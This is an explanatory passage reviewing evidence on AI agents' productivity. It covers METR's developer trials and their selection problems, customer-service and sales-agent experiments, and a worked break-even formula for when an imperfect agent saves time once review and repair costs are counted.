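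The trend is more convincing than any single figure, because the models judged every quarter in the same way. Even so, Epoch calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. METR (2026) gives the example of people using AI to make nice-to-have tools they would never have spent a day writing by hand. The estimate would count a full day saved, although the engineer has gained only a minor tool.

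### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial deals with this better, because it compares tasks that developers had already decided to do. The best-known one is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025). In it, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

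That result comes from a trial of early-2025 tools with developers who knew their projects extremely well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

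METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

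A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back a few of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the last task, the trial would show no saving.

Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

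METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". A speedup is plausible, but the intervals around both estimates include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used deliberately generous assumptions to fill in the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

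METR has since turned partly to surveys. In one from May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and was about value instead of time. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

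### Outside software

Very little comparable evidence exists for agents in other kinds of work. The best-known result concerns an assistant that suggests replies to customer-support workers. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), access to it raised productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% among less experienced workers. The workers read every suggestion and decided what to send, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform alone.

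*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 randomly selected customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. One group supervised an agent on the chats it was suited to and handled the rest themselves, while the other group handled every chat themselves. A fair comparison has to include the chats the agent didn't handle, because supervising the agent takes workers' attention away from those chats.

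The experiment lasted only 17 days, and Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the next day, which left no comparison group for studying longer-term effects. Workers got paid for suitable chats whether they or the agent resolved them, so they had no financial reason to keep the agent out, but they may have had too little reason to take over when it struggled.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a five-month trial of a sales agent on 100 websites, with visitors assigned at random. On 80 of the sites, 20% of visitors saw no agent, and the trial compares revenue per visitor with and without one. This comparison matters because many customers would have bought something without the agent. If 3.0% of visitors buy without an agent and 3.2% buy with one, the agent has caused only one sale in 16, however many buyers it talked to. On the other 20 sites, some visitors chatted with human staff,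 so the trial can also compare the agent with them.

### When an imperfect agent pays

None of these studies gives a success rate above which an agent is worth using, because that depends on the job. Let h be the time a person needs to do the task by hand, r the time needed to review the agent's result, and f the time needed to repair a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, each task takes an average of r + (1 − p) × f of a person's time. The agent saves time if that is less than h, which means that p has to be higher than

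break-even success rate = 1 − (h − r) / f

Suppose a code change takes an hour by hand and an agent's version takes 15 minutes to review, and that the developer starts again by hand if the agent fails. The break-even success rate is the review time divided by the time by hand, or 25%. Devin succeeded on 15% of Answer.AI's tasks, so on the same assumptions it would have saved time only if writing the instructions and checking the result took less than 15% of the time needed to do the job by hand.

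Failures usually cost more than that, because the developer may spend half an hour working out what the agent did or may miss the mistake entirely. In the last two rows below, f is the average cost of a failure, whether caught or missed.

| Code change that takes 60 minutes by hand | Review | Average cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer starts again after a failure | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 25% |
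| Repairs take longer than starting again | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | 50% |
| The same, but review is slower | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 67% |
| The reviewer misses a fifth of failures, and each miss costs ten hours | 15 minutes | 168 minutes | 73% |
| Nobody reviews, and each failure costs ten hours | None | 600 minutes | 90% |

With the numbers in the last two rows, skipping review still saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than about 96.5% of the time. The developers who merge their own agents' work within minutes may be making roughly this calculation, though few of them can know their agent's success rate that precisely.

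Short tasks require much higher accuracy. If an employee can issue a refund in four minutes and a wrong one takes two hours to fix, an unchecked agent has to be right about 97% of the time to avoid losing time overall.

An agent can also waste a lot of time on some tasks even when its average success rate is high enough to save time overall. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one kind of task and 15% of another, and a company has 50 of each, with the times in the table's second row. The average of 55% is just above the break-even rate, so giving the agent all 100 tasks saves 7.5 hours, but giving it only the first kind saves almost 34 hours.
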